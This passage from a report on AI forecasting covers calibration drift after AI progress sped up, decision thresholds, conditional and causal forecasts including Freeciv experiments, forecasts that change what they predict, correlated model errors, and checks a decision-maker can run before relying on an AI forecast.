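Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most forecasters' but still far too low. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

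Settling forecasts early exaggerates the pattern a little, because by October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be too high. But early settlement can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath.

#### Two possible trends

Todd's explanation is that AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster one continued.

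A forecaster in that position can look miscalibrated even if its uncertainty is reasonable. Suppose each of 100 events has a 10% chance of happening if progress is slow and a 70% chance if it is fast, and the two are equally likely. The right forecast for each event is 40%. But the same trend governs all 100, so either about 10 or about 70 of them will happen. Either way, the forecaster will appear to be off by about 30 points. Todd's misses are linked like the ceasefire questions in the Metaculus Cup example, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be.

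But the forecaster should recover quickly. If three of the first four events happen, the fast trend becomes about 114 times as likely as the slow one, and the next forecast should be almost 70%. A forecaster who still says 40% at that point has made a real mistake. Todd says he had corrected his own mistake by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

Other forecasters are still revising their estimates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest revision by the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Before METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, the most bullish member of the group gave a 50% chance that by 2029 a company would prefer AI to its whole human research staff. By November 2026, all of them expected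 this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The revision may be right, but a forecaster who has just been too slow can also overreact, and the outcome isn't known yet.

#### Why adding a fixed amount to every forecast would not work

Drift affected only some questions about AI, so raising every forecast about AI would be a mistake. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

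Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the questions that matter are changing. Forecasters who did well on AI mostly extended technical trends, while its future now depends more on politics, the economy and culture. *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay from 2021, correctly predicted chatbots and AI agents. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, which didn't happen as described. *AI 2027* has been roughly on track technically, but it expected China to centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, and those companies still compete. Two works by overlapping authors are a small sample, but they illustrate how a good record on one kind of question can hide a poor one on another, and how the mix of questions can change as the world does.

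### What forecasters can do about drift

The most direct remedy is to refit the correction often on recent questions, but there are few of them. With 50 settled questions and a true base rate of 20%, the measured rate will typically fall between 9% and 31%. A 60% forecast that should be corrected to 36% could then be corrected to anything from 18% to 50%. Using more questions reduces this noise, but it means including some from before the base rate changed. Questions that settle early can also have an unusual yes rate, as Lehmann found on Metaculus.

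Forecasters can sometimes estimate the new base rate before any question settles. The forecaster who said 70% or 20% gave the higher forecast to 70% of the yes questions and 20% of the no questions. If it now gives the higher forecast to 30% of all questions, the new base rate π′ must satisfy

0.7π′ + 0.2(1 − π′) = 0.3

so π′ is 20%. This relies on the same assumption as the correction itself. If the forecaster is saying 70% less often because it has already adapted, the estimate will be wrong.

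Recent news helps with changes that no set of old questions could reveal. After the Navier–Stokes result, the chance of AI solving a second Millennium problem was clearly higher than it had seemed in the summer. Later in September, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* that OpenAI was already close. A forecaster with access to the news could take this into account at once, while a formula fitted to summer questions would have kept making the same adjustment.

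Forecasters can also allow for a break in advance, by giving wider ranges for quantities and less extreme probabilities for events. Suppose an event has a 5% chance if the current trend holds and a 50% chance if it breaks, and a break has a 10% chance. The forecast should be

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%

Compared with saying 5%, this worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.002 if the trend holds and improves it by 0.038 if the trend breaks. It improves the score on average if breaks occur more than about one time in twenty. But the forecaster has to know whether a break would make the event more or less likely. Moving every forecast towards 50% makes the score worse when the base rate is falling and the forecast is already too high.

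#### Can reasoning models adapt by themselves?

Unlike a fixed formula, a reasoning model can adjust a single forecast because the question concerns one of five candidates or because a regulator has changed. If this argument is right, drift is mainly a problem for formulas, and better models will need formulas less.

The best evidence for it is that Dai and colleagues' calibrator succeeded on Kalshi, where fixed formulas failed. But the calibrator is a small model that does no explicit reasoning. Giving it the larger model's reasons as well as its forecast brought almost no benefit on the familiar sites, where Claude Sonnet 4's ECE rose from 0.036 to 0.041. Dai and colleagues didn't report whether the reasons helped on Kalshi, where they would have been more useful.

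Other evidence is less encouraging. Nel instructed the models in KalshiBench to consider base rates and to be calibrated, but they were still overconfident. According to Alexander, AI forecasters also shared the low forecasts for the Millennium problems, even though the best of them read the news and reason at length. Models can adapt only to changes they have evidence of, and there may have been too little evidence of this one until September. They may also have learned from human writing that such problems take decades.

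Direct tests of how forecasters cope with a break in trend are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first settled questions from a tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters, but the participants made their forecasts in 2022, so the results can't show how anyone adapted later. A suitable test would run one model live on the same kinds of question for months before and after a break, with and without a fixed correction, and measure how long each version takes to become calibrated again.

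## What would calibrated AI forecasters change in strategic decisions?

The best AI systems now forecast short-term questions about as well as top human forecasters, but a forecast is worth something to a decision-maker only if it could change the decision. The simplest case is a precaution that costs C and fully prevents a loss of L. Without the precaution, the expected loss is the probability of the event, p, times L. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

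p > C/L

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10, so it is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above 10%. If a forecaster says 5% when the true chance is 15%, the decision-maker skips the precaution and faces an expected loss of 1.5 instead of paying 1. A forecast of 40% would have been off by 25 percentage points instead of 10, but it would have led to the right decision.

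### Errors at low probabilities

Average calibration can hide the errors that matter most to a particular decision-maker. Suppose two forecasters each make 1,000 forecasts and are perfectly calibrated on 900 of them. On the other 100, one forecasts 5% when 15% of the events happen, and the other forecasts 60% when 80% happen. The first has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 and the second has 0.02. But for a decision-maker with a threshold of 10%, the first forecaster's errors add 50 to total costs (0.5 for each of the 100 forecasts), while the second's add nothing.

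Strategic risks such as wars and pandemics tend to have low thresholds for action because the loss is so large compared with the cost of preparing. Forecasts of such risks that seem close may therefore still lead to different decisions. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a report from Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists about US democracy, compared forecasts from those experts, the Metaculus crowd and three AI systems. One of the events they agreed on most closely was a suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, in 2027 or 2028. The forecasts ranged from 4% to 11%, so someone with a threshold of 10% would act if they relied on the highest forecast but not if they relied on the lowest.

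There is also evidence that better models can be worse at forecasting extremes. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), a paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, tested about 30 models on ranges rather than single probabilities. Each model gave, for example, a value that the true figure had only a 10% chance of exceeding. One test used 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962. The models saw twelve weeks of rising case numbers, without being told what the numbers represented. Models with higher scores on general benchmarks made better forecasts two weeks ahead (rank correlation 0.64) but worse ones twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). The stronger models had recognised the exponential growth and raised the top of their ranges to follow it, but the outbreaks then peaked.

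The Institute's team found the same reversal in simulated epidemics, but not in a control series with linear growth and a similar crash, where stronger models did better. The problem didn't show up in yes-or-no scoring on measles, because a forecast of whether cases will pass some ordinary level isn't penalised for a wildly high upper limit. Most of these forecasts were based on unlabelled numbers, whereas a real user would supply context. Telling the models that the measles series showed a communicable disease removed most of the reversal at twenty weeks. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices, but still followed the trend and gave a median forecast about seven million times too high.

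Overestimating growth can lead to too much preparation or too little, depending on whether the growth is harmful or beneficial. A hospital that relied on the forecast ranges for measles would have bought too many beds. A finance ministry that wrongly expects its reserves to keep growing will save too little.

### Telling one risk from another

A calibrated forecaster with no discrimination is of little use here. Suppose a decision-maker faces many risks, 20% of which come true, with C at 1 and L at 10 as before. A forecaster who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated, and the decision-maker takes every precaution at a cost of 1 each. Another forecaster, also calibrated, says 2% for half of the risks and 38% for the rest. Now the decision-maker takes precautions against only the second half, and the average cost falls to

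0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.6

If the precaution cost 5 instead of 1, the threshold would be 50%. Neither forecaster gives a probability that high, so the better one would save nothing. A given improvement in Brier score therefore doesn't produce a fixed improvement in decisions. Tiwari and colleagues make this point about their own blended forecasts, describing the gains as improvements in accuracy, not in decision quality.

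### Forecasts that depend on the decision

Few precautions prevent a loss completely. If the chance of the loss is p₀ without the precaution and p₁ with it, the rule becomes

p₀ − p₁ > C/L

The decision-maker now needs two forecasts, one for each choice, and the difference between them has to be the effect of the choice.

Ordinary conditional forecasts often fail this test. Alexander gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps them win and then continues. The forecast would be correct, but it wouldn't show that electing Democrats harms the economy.

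FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused disaster with more than $1 billion in damages, depending on whether the US legislated a pause in training frontier AI by the end of 2026. The forecasts were 62% with a pause and 8% without. The model's explanation was that Congress would almost certainly pass such a law only after a severe shock, which would also make large damages likely. A policymaker who saw only the two numbers could easily conclude that a pause is extremely dangerous.

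Both forecasts can be right even if a pause reduces the risk. Suppose a shock has a 2% chance of happening, and Congress would pass a pause 60% of the time after a shock and 0.3% of the time otherwise.

| | Chance | Disaster if there is a pause | Disaster if there is no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 2% | 76% | 86% |
| No shock | 98% | 5% | 7% |

A pause lowers the risk in both rows. But about 80% of pauses follow a shock, so the chance of disaster given a pause is 62%, compared with 8% given no pause. To find the effect of the pause itself, the forecaster has to keep the chance of a shock the same for both choices:

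P(disaster | do(pause)) = Σₛ P(s) · P(disaster | pause, s)

Here, s is either "shock" or "no shock", and "do" means that someone imposes the pause regardless of circumstances. The formula gives 6.4% with a pause and 8.6% without one. It works only if the shock comes before the decision and is the only thing that affects both the decision and the outcome.

Alexander suggests that AI could do this at a scale people can't. Ten yes-or-no background conditions have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel, but an AI system could forecast each one for a modest fee. He says that at least one company tries something like this, but that nobody has studied how well it works. Adding conditions gives a causal answer only if the list includes every important common cause and leaves out consequences of the decision, since holding those fixed would remove part of the effect.

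FutureSearch's simpler approach is to tell its system to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical, including how other people would react. The company recommends this only when one identifiable person supplies the context and will soon make a decision that is hard to reverse. Grants fit these conditions well, but a law on AI training doesn't, and the company says it has not fixed that example. It says the method appears to work as well as a great human adviser, but it bases this on reading the system's reasoning, while its record of accurate forecasts comes from ordinary questions.

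Conditional forecasts are still the right forecasts to use for events the decision-maker doesn't control. An insurer deciding how worried to be if Congress passes a pause should use the 62% conditional forecast. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* gives the same advice.

AI may be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found this gap to be significant about a year before his November 2026 essay, apparently because AI systems didn't fully understand what a condition meant, but he gives no figures. The experts he spoke to think AI is still behind top superforecasters on such questions and expect it to improve gradually. The Institute is working on a new test.

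### Experiments in Freeciv

Real events can seldom settle a causal question, because we see the outcome of only one choice. Researchers who estimate causal effects have long tested their methods on simulators, where, as *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) explains, they can calculate the effect of any change exactly. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), the Institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The researchers stop a game between computer players at turn 60 and give the forecaster a written report on it. To test a causal forecast, they copy the saved game, change one thing in the copy, and continue the game from there.

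Two pilot studies altered a game by changing a civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. Nine models made forecasts with and without information about the change, and both sets were compared with what happened in the altered game. For every model, this information brought the forecasts closer to the outcome on average, with gains of 0.013 to 0.062.

Those gains don't mean that the forecasts were good, because a model can move its forecast in the right direction and still be badly wrong about the result. As a control, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, and its Brier score stayed about the same (0.165 against 0.169). With the real change of government, it scored 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%.

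Freeciv forecasts also show how unreliable stated limits can be. Models estimated a level that a civilisation's treasury had a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, treasuries fell below that level about half the time, so someone willing to accept a 10% risk would have faced a risk of about 50%.

Alexander argues that the real world is harder to forecast than the game, but that the gaps between plain, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in both. This is plausible but untested. Across 30 models, scores on ordinary yes-or-no questions in the game correlated at 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions, so the two tests have something in common. But the game's rules never change, and its computer players follow fixed scripts. Lee and colleagues call the causal pilots demonstrations. They haven't yet released a test of ordinary conditional forecasts,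 the kind on which the Institute reportedly found AI weakest.

### The case for large gains

People who expect AI forecasters to change decisions mostly point to their low cost. Astral Codex Ten describes asking FutureSearch's system whether a new project would halve the rate of respiratory infections such as colds in the US by 2040. The answer, 7%, took five minutes and cost $8. A human panel would have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so institutions use panels only for a few very important questions.

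In the threshold-rule example above, the better forecaster saved 40% of the precaution's cost per risk. At that rate, a $20,000 forecast would save more than its price only if the precaution cost more than $50,000, while an $8 forecast would do so for any precaution that cost more than $20. AI forecasts may not need to be as good as the best human ones to be useful. *Forecasting with LLMs*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that analysts' time limits how many forecasts intelligence agencies and investors can make, so a merely decent AI forecaster could help them.

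Another argument for AI forecasters is that their accuracy is easier to check than that of human experts. At a conference in June 2026, the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that experts like to call something "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026). A prominent expert has little to gain from giving a number that may turn out wrong. Nobody can compare "a distinct possibility" with a threshold of 10% or work out afterwards whether the expert was calibrated. An AI system gives a number every time, and anyone can keep a record. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a well-known system could build a public reputation like that of the election forecaster Nate Silver, but everybody could consult it.

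AI forecasts could also provide early warning, because a system can update hundreds of them every day. Choosing which events to forecast is a separate problem. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions about AI risk, looking for those whose answers would most change the experts' minds. Bright Line Watch and Metaculus run the Democracy Threat Index, a warning system for US democracy with 39 questions on events such as mass pardons of the president's allies.

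Such an index needs careful reading. A forecast for "by the end of the year" should fall as the year passes, even if the danger stays the same. If an event has a 20% chance over a full year at a constant rate, its chance over the last three months is

1 − 0.8^(1/4) ≈ 5%

A forecast that drops from 20% in January to 10% in October therefore means the danger has roughly doubled. When Bright Line Watch adjusted for this, most forecasts that had fallen during 2026 were stable. One forecast, on whether the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition figure, had risen. The index also depends on who picks the questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* points out.

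The most ambitious hope is to use AI forecasts to compare policies. Prediction markets handle conditional questions badly, partly because they have to refund every bet when the condition isn't met. An AI system can answer as many as a user wants to ask. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a voter who asks what the country would look like under each candidate. A forecast of a recession under one and a boom under the other might decide their vote. Such comparisons depend on causal forecasts, which nobody has yet shown to work outside a game.

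### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose officials act whenever the published chance of an epidemic is above 10%, and acting lowers the true chance from 15% to 2%. No published forecast can then be accurate, because any forecast above 10% leads officials to act, which makes the true chance 2%, and any forecast of 10% or less leaves it at 15%.

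*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) analyzes this problem mathematically, using the example of Covid forecasts that lead to social distancing. It proposes publishing a forecast for each possible response, here 15% without action and 2% with it, as climate scientists publish temperature projections for different levels of emissions. Both forecasts can be right, but only the one for the response officials choose can be checked against what happens.

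Warnings that prompt preventive action cause trouble for recalibration. Suppose a system publishes a single forecast of 15% for each of 100 risks, and officials act on all of them. About two happen. The system looks badly overconfident, so its developer fits a correction that turns 15% into 2%. Officials then stop acting, and about 15 of the next 100 happen. Any calibration record for warnings has to account for what people did in response.

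Other forecasts help cause what they predict. If depositors trust a system that gives a bank a 30% chance of failing, they may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, worries about who controls such a system, since some of the world's most powerful companies own the leading models and predictions are often attempts to shape the future. If a company's forecasts influence events, the company could look accurate partly because people believed it.

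### When everyone uses the same model

If many decision-makers rely on one model, they will make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose 100 cities each decide whether to prepare for a flood, and each has a forecaster with a 10% chance of badly underestimating the danger. If the forecasters make independent errors, about ten cities will be unprepared, and their neighbours can help. If all the cities use the same model, there is a 10% chance that none of them is prepared. The average number of unprepared cities is ten in both cases, but with independent errors there is almost no chance that all 100 are unprepared at once.

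Using a different company's system may not help much, because Merrill and colleagues found that models across families tend to follow growth trends that have broken. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes a similar fault in Claude Opus 4.6 and other agents, which relied on historical patterns that no longer applied, as in a question about EU sanctions on Iran. Faults like these do the most damage when a long-standing pattern breaks, which is also when many organisations need to change their plans.

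Agreement between AI systems is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. When Astral Codex Ten put the question about colds to a second company, Preseen, the answer was 8.8%, close to FutureSearch's 7%. A human superforecaster's estimate of 5% to 10% was better confirmation, because she was less likely to share the systems' errors. In Bright Line Watch's comparison, three AI systems gave estimates of 5%, 6% and 9% that the president's net worth would reach four times its earlier value by the end of 2026, while the Metaculus crowd gave 33%. The systems' agreement doesn't show whether they share an insight or a mistake.

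Astral Codex Ten expects prediction markets to solve this problem, because hundreds of AI agents would bet against each other and the biased ones would lose money. That would remove errors the agents don't share, but if nearly all of them miss the same break in a trend, the price won't reflect it either.

### Shaded forecasts and leaders who don't listen

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only when the score is all that the forecaster cares about. Suppose clients blame a forecasting company more for disasters it missed than for false alarms. We can represent this by a bonus of k times the stated probability, added to the negative Brier score. If the company believes the chance is q and reports p, its expected reward is

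−(p − q)² − q(1 − q) + kp

which is highest at p = q + k/2. With k at 0.1, the company adds five points to every forecast. A 6% risk becomes 11% and crosses the 10% threshold, so the client pays for a precaution it doesn't need. A company that wants to please a client with a favourite project has the opposite incentive.

The people who supply the information can also bias a forecast. In FutureSearch's grantmaking service, much of the context may come from the grant application, which the applicant wrote to get the money. Astral Codex Ten also raises the possibility that governments could require AI companies to produce politically convenient forecasts.

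Even an honest forecast may have no effect. Scott Alexander notes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that governments already adopt policies that hardly any expert supports, so one more expert may not matter. He himself dismissed a forecast after asking two AI systems about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a goal his own movement is working towards. They gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%, and he decided the question was outside their competence. He may be right, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, but any leader could dismiss an unwelcome forecast for the same reason.

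Officials also have little time. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes a policy official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting ran a competition in which entrants turned forecasts on five AI scenarios into short policy papers for that reader. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, argues that researchers should start from the questions policymakers care about instead of the academic literature. AI systems may not be much help in writing such questions yet. In Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, Grok wrote war questions that nobody could settle until long after the fighting was over.

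### People and institutions that use AI forecasts

*AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on people working with AI forecasts. Some participants used an assistant designed to advise like a superforecaster, while others used one designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both groups' forecasts were roughly a quarter more accurate than those of a control group, whose weaker assistant gave no forecasts. Surprisingly, the bad adviser helped nearly as much as the good one. Participants may have benefited more from the information and discussion than from the adviser's numbers. However, the experiment measured forecasts rather than decisions, and participants answered only six questions, so one unusual question could have a large effect on the results.

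People may lose some of the benefit of forecasting when a machine does all of it. Harford compares this to having an AI write an essay, where the person who asked for it hasn't thought the subject through, however good the result. He cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes that found taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised.

Bright Line Watch offers the most detailed public example of researchers using AI forecasts. In the summer of 2026, it collected forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch on the questions in its index. The systems were useful partly for the evidence they found. The Metaculus crowd gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign by the end of 2026. Preseen and FutureSearch gave 100% and 99%, because a former vice admiral had already filed to run for Congress in January,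 soon enough after her service to count. Metaculus then settled the question as yes. FutureSearch also found a government contract that settled a second question. Cases cited by Preseen and FutureSearch led Metaculus to cancel a third question because its criteria were faulty.

On four other questions, one or both systems gave high probabilities because they judged that existing evidence was already enough, or nearly enough, for a yes, and Bright Line Watch disagreed. For example, Preseen gave a 98% chance that some state would no longer have a certain kind of free-speech law, while Metaculus gave 3%. An AI forecast near 100% may therefore depend on how the system interpreted the question, which a person can check right away.

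For 2027 and 2028, when none of the events in question could have happened yet, the typical AI forecast was much closer to the crowd's, with a correlation of 0.88 compared with 0.30 for the earlier period. Large differences remained on some questions. For example, the crowd gave a 45% chance that the president or another official would tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order, while the AI systems gave 11% to 17%. The systems' average forecasts also differed, at 42% for FutureSearch, 34% for Mantic and 31% for Preseen. At least two of the systems must be miscalibrated on these questions, but nobody will know which until the outcomes are in.

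Bright Line Watch also asked two of the systems what would follow if each of six events occurred. In one explanation, FutureSearch's system failed to assume that the event had happened. The Institute reportedly found this kind of mistake in its earlier test.

Investors have clearer thresholds than most decision-makers. In merger arbitrage, a trader buys shares in a company that another firm has agreed to take over. Suppose the offer is $100 per share, the shares trade at $95, and they would fall to $70 if the deal collapsed. The trader gains $5 or loses $25, so buying is profitable on average only if the deal has more than an 83% chance of closing. The forecaster's calibration therefore matters much more near that threshold, between about 75% and 95%, than at 20%. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) reports that a system trained for this task beat the probabilities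 implied by share prices on deals held back from training. Those deals had already settled, so the result has the usual weaknesses of a backtest.

Public examples of governments basing decisions on AI forecasts are hard to find. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, told the June conference that she wants predictive tools to take her "up to the point of decision", with a human responsible for what happens next. She judges disaster management by the harm it prevents, such as when 4,000 people die instead of 100,000. This is a reason to forecast the effect of each possible response as well as the chance of the disaster.

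### What to ask before relying on a forecast

A decision-maker can start by working out their own threshold and asking how wrong the forecast would have to be to change the decision. With a threshold of 10%, a forecast of 40% leaves plenty of room for error and one of 8% leaves almost none. If the decision is a close one, several checks are worth the trouble:

- Ask for the system's live record on similar questions at probabilities near the threshold. About 100 independent forecasts of 5% are enough to notice if the true rate is 15%. Noticing that a forecast of 1% should have been 3% takes about 500.
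- Make sure that the record includes every forecast, with its date. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) keeps settled and cancelled questions on display for this reason. For warnings, the record should also show whether anyone acted on them.
- Ask the same question in several ways, including its opposite. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested whether models' probabilities for stock returns were consistent with each other, and found that irrelevant details could make the inconsistency about ten times as large. If a change of wording moves the forecast across the threshold, the forecast can't decide the matter.
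- For a choice between options, ask why the forecasts for the options differ. If the explanation is about what must have happened for someone to choose an option, as with the AI pause, the difference doesn't measure the option's effect.
- Read the explanation of any forecast close to 0% or 100%, and check whether it rests on a disputed reading of the question.
- Get a second forecast from a source that is unlikely to share the first one's errors. A person who hasn't seen the AI's answer is a better choice than another system built on the same model.
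- For quantities, ask how often the true value fell outside the system's stated limits, separately for the high and low ends and for forecasts as far ahead as the decision requires.
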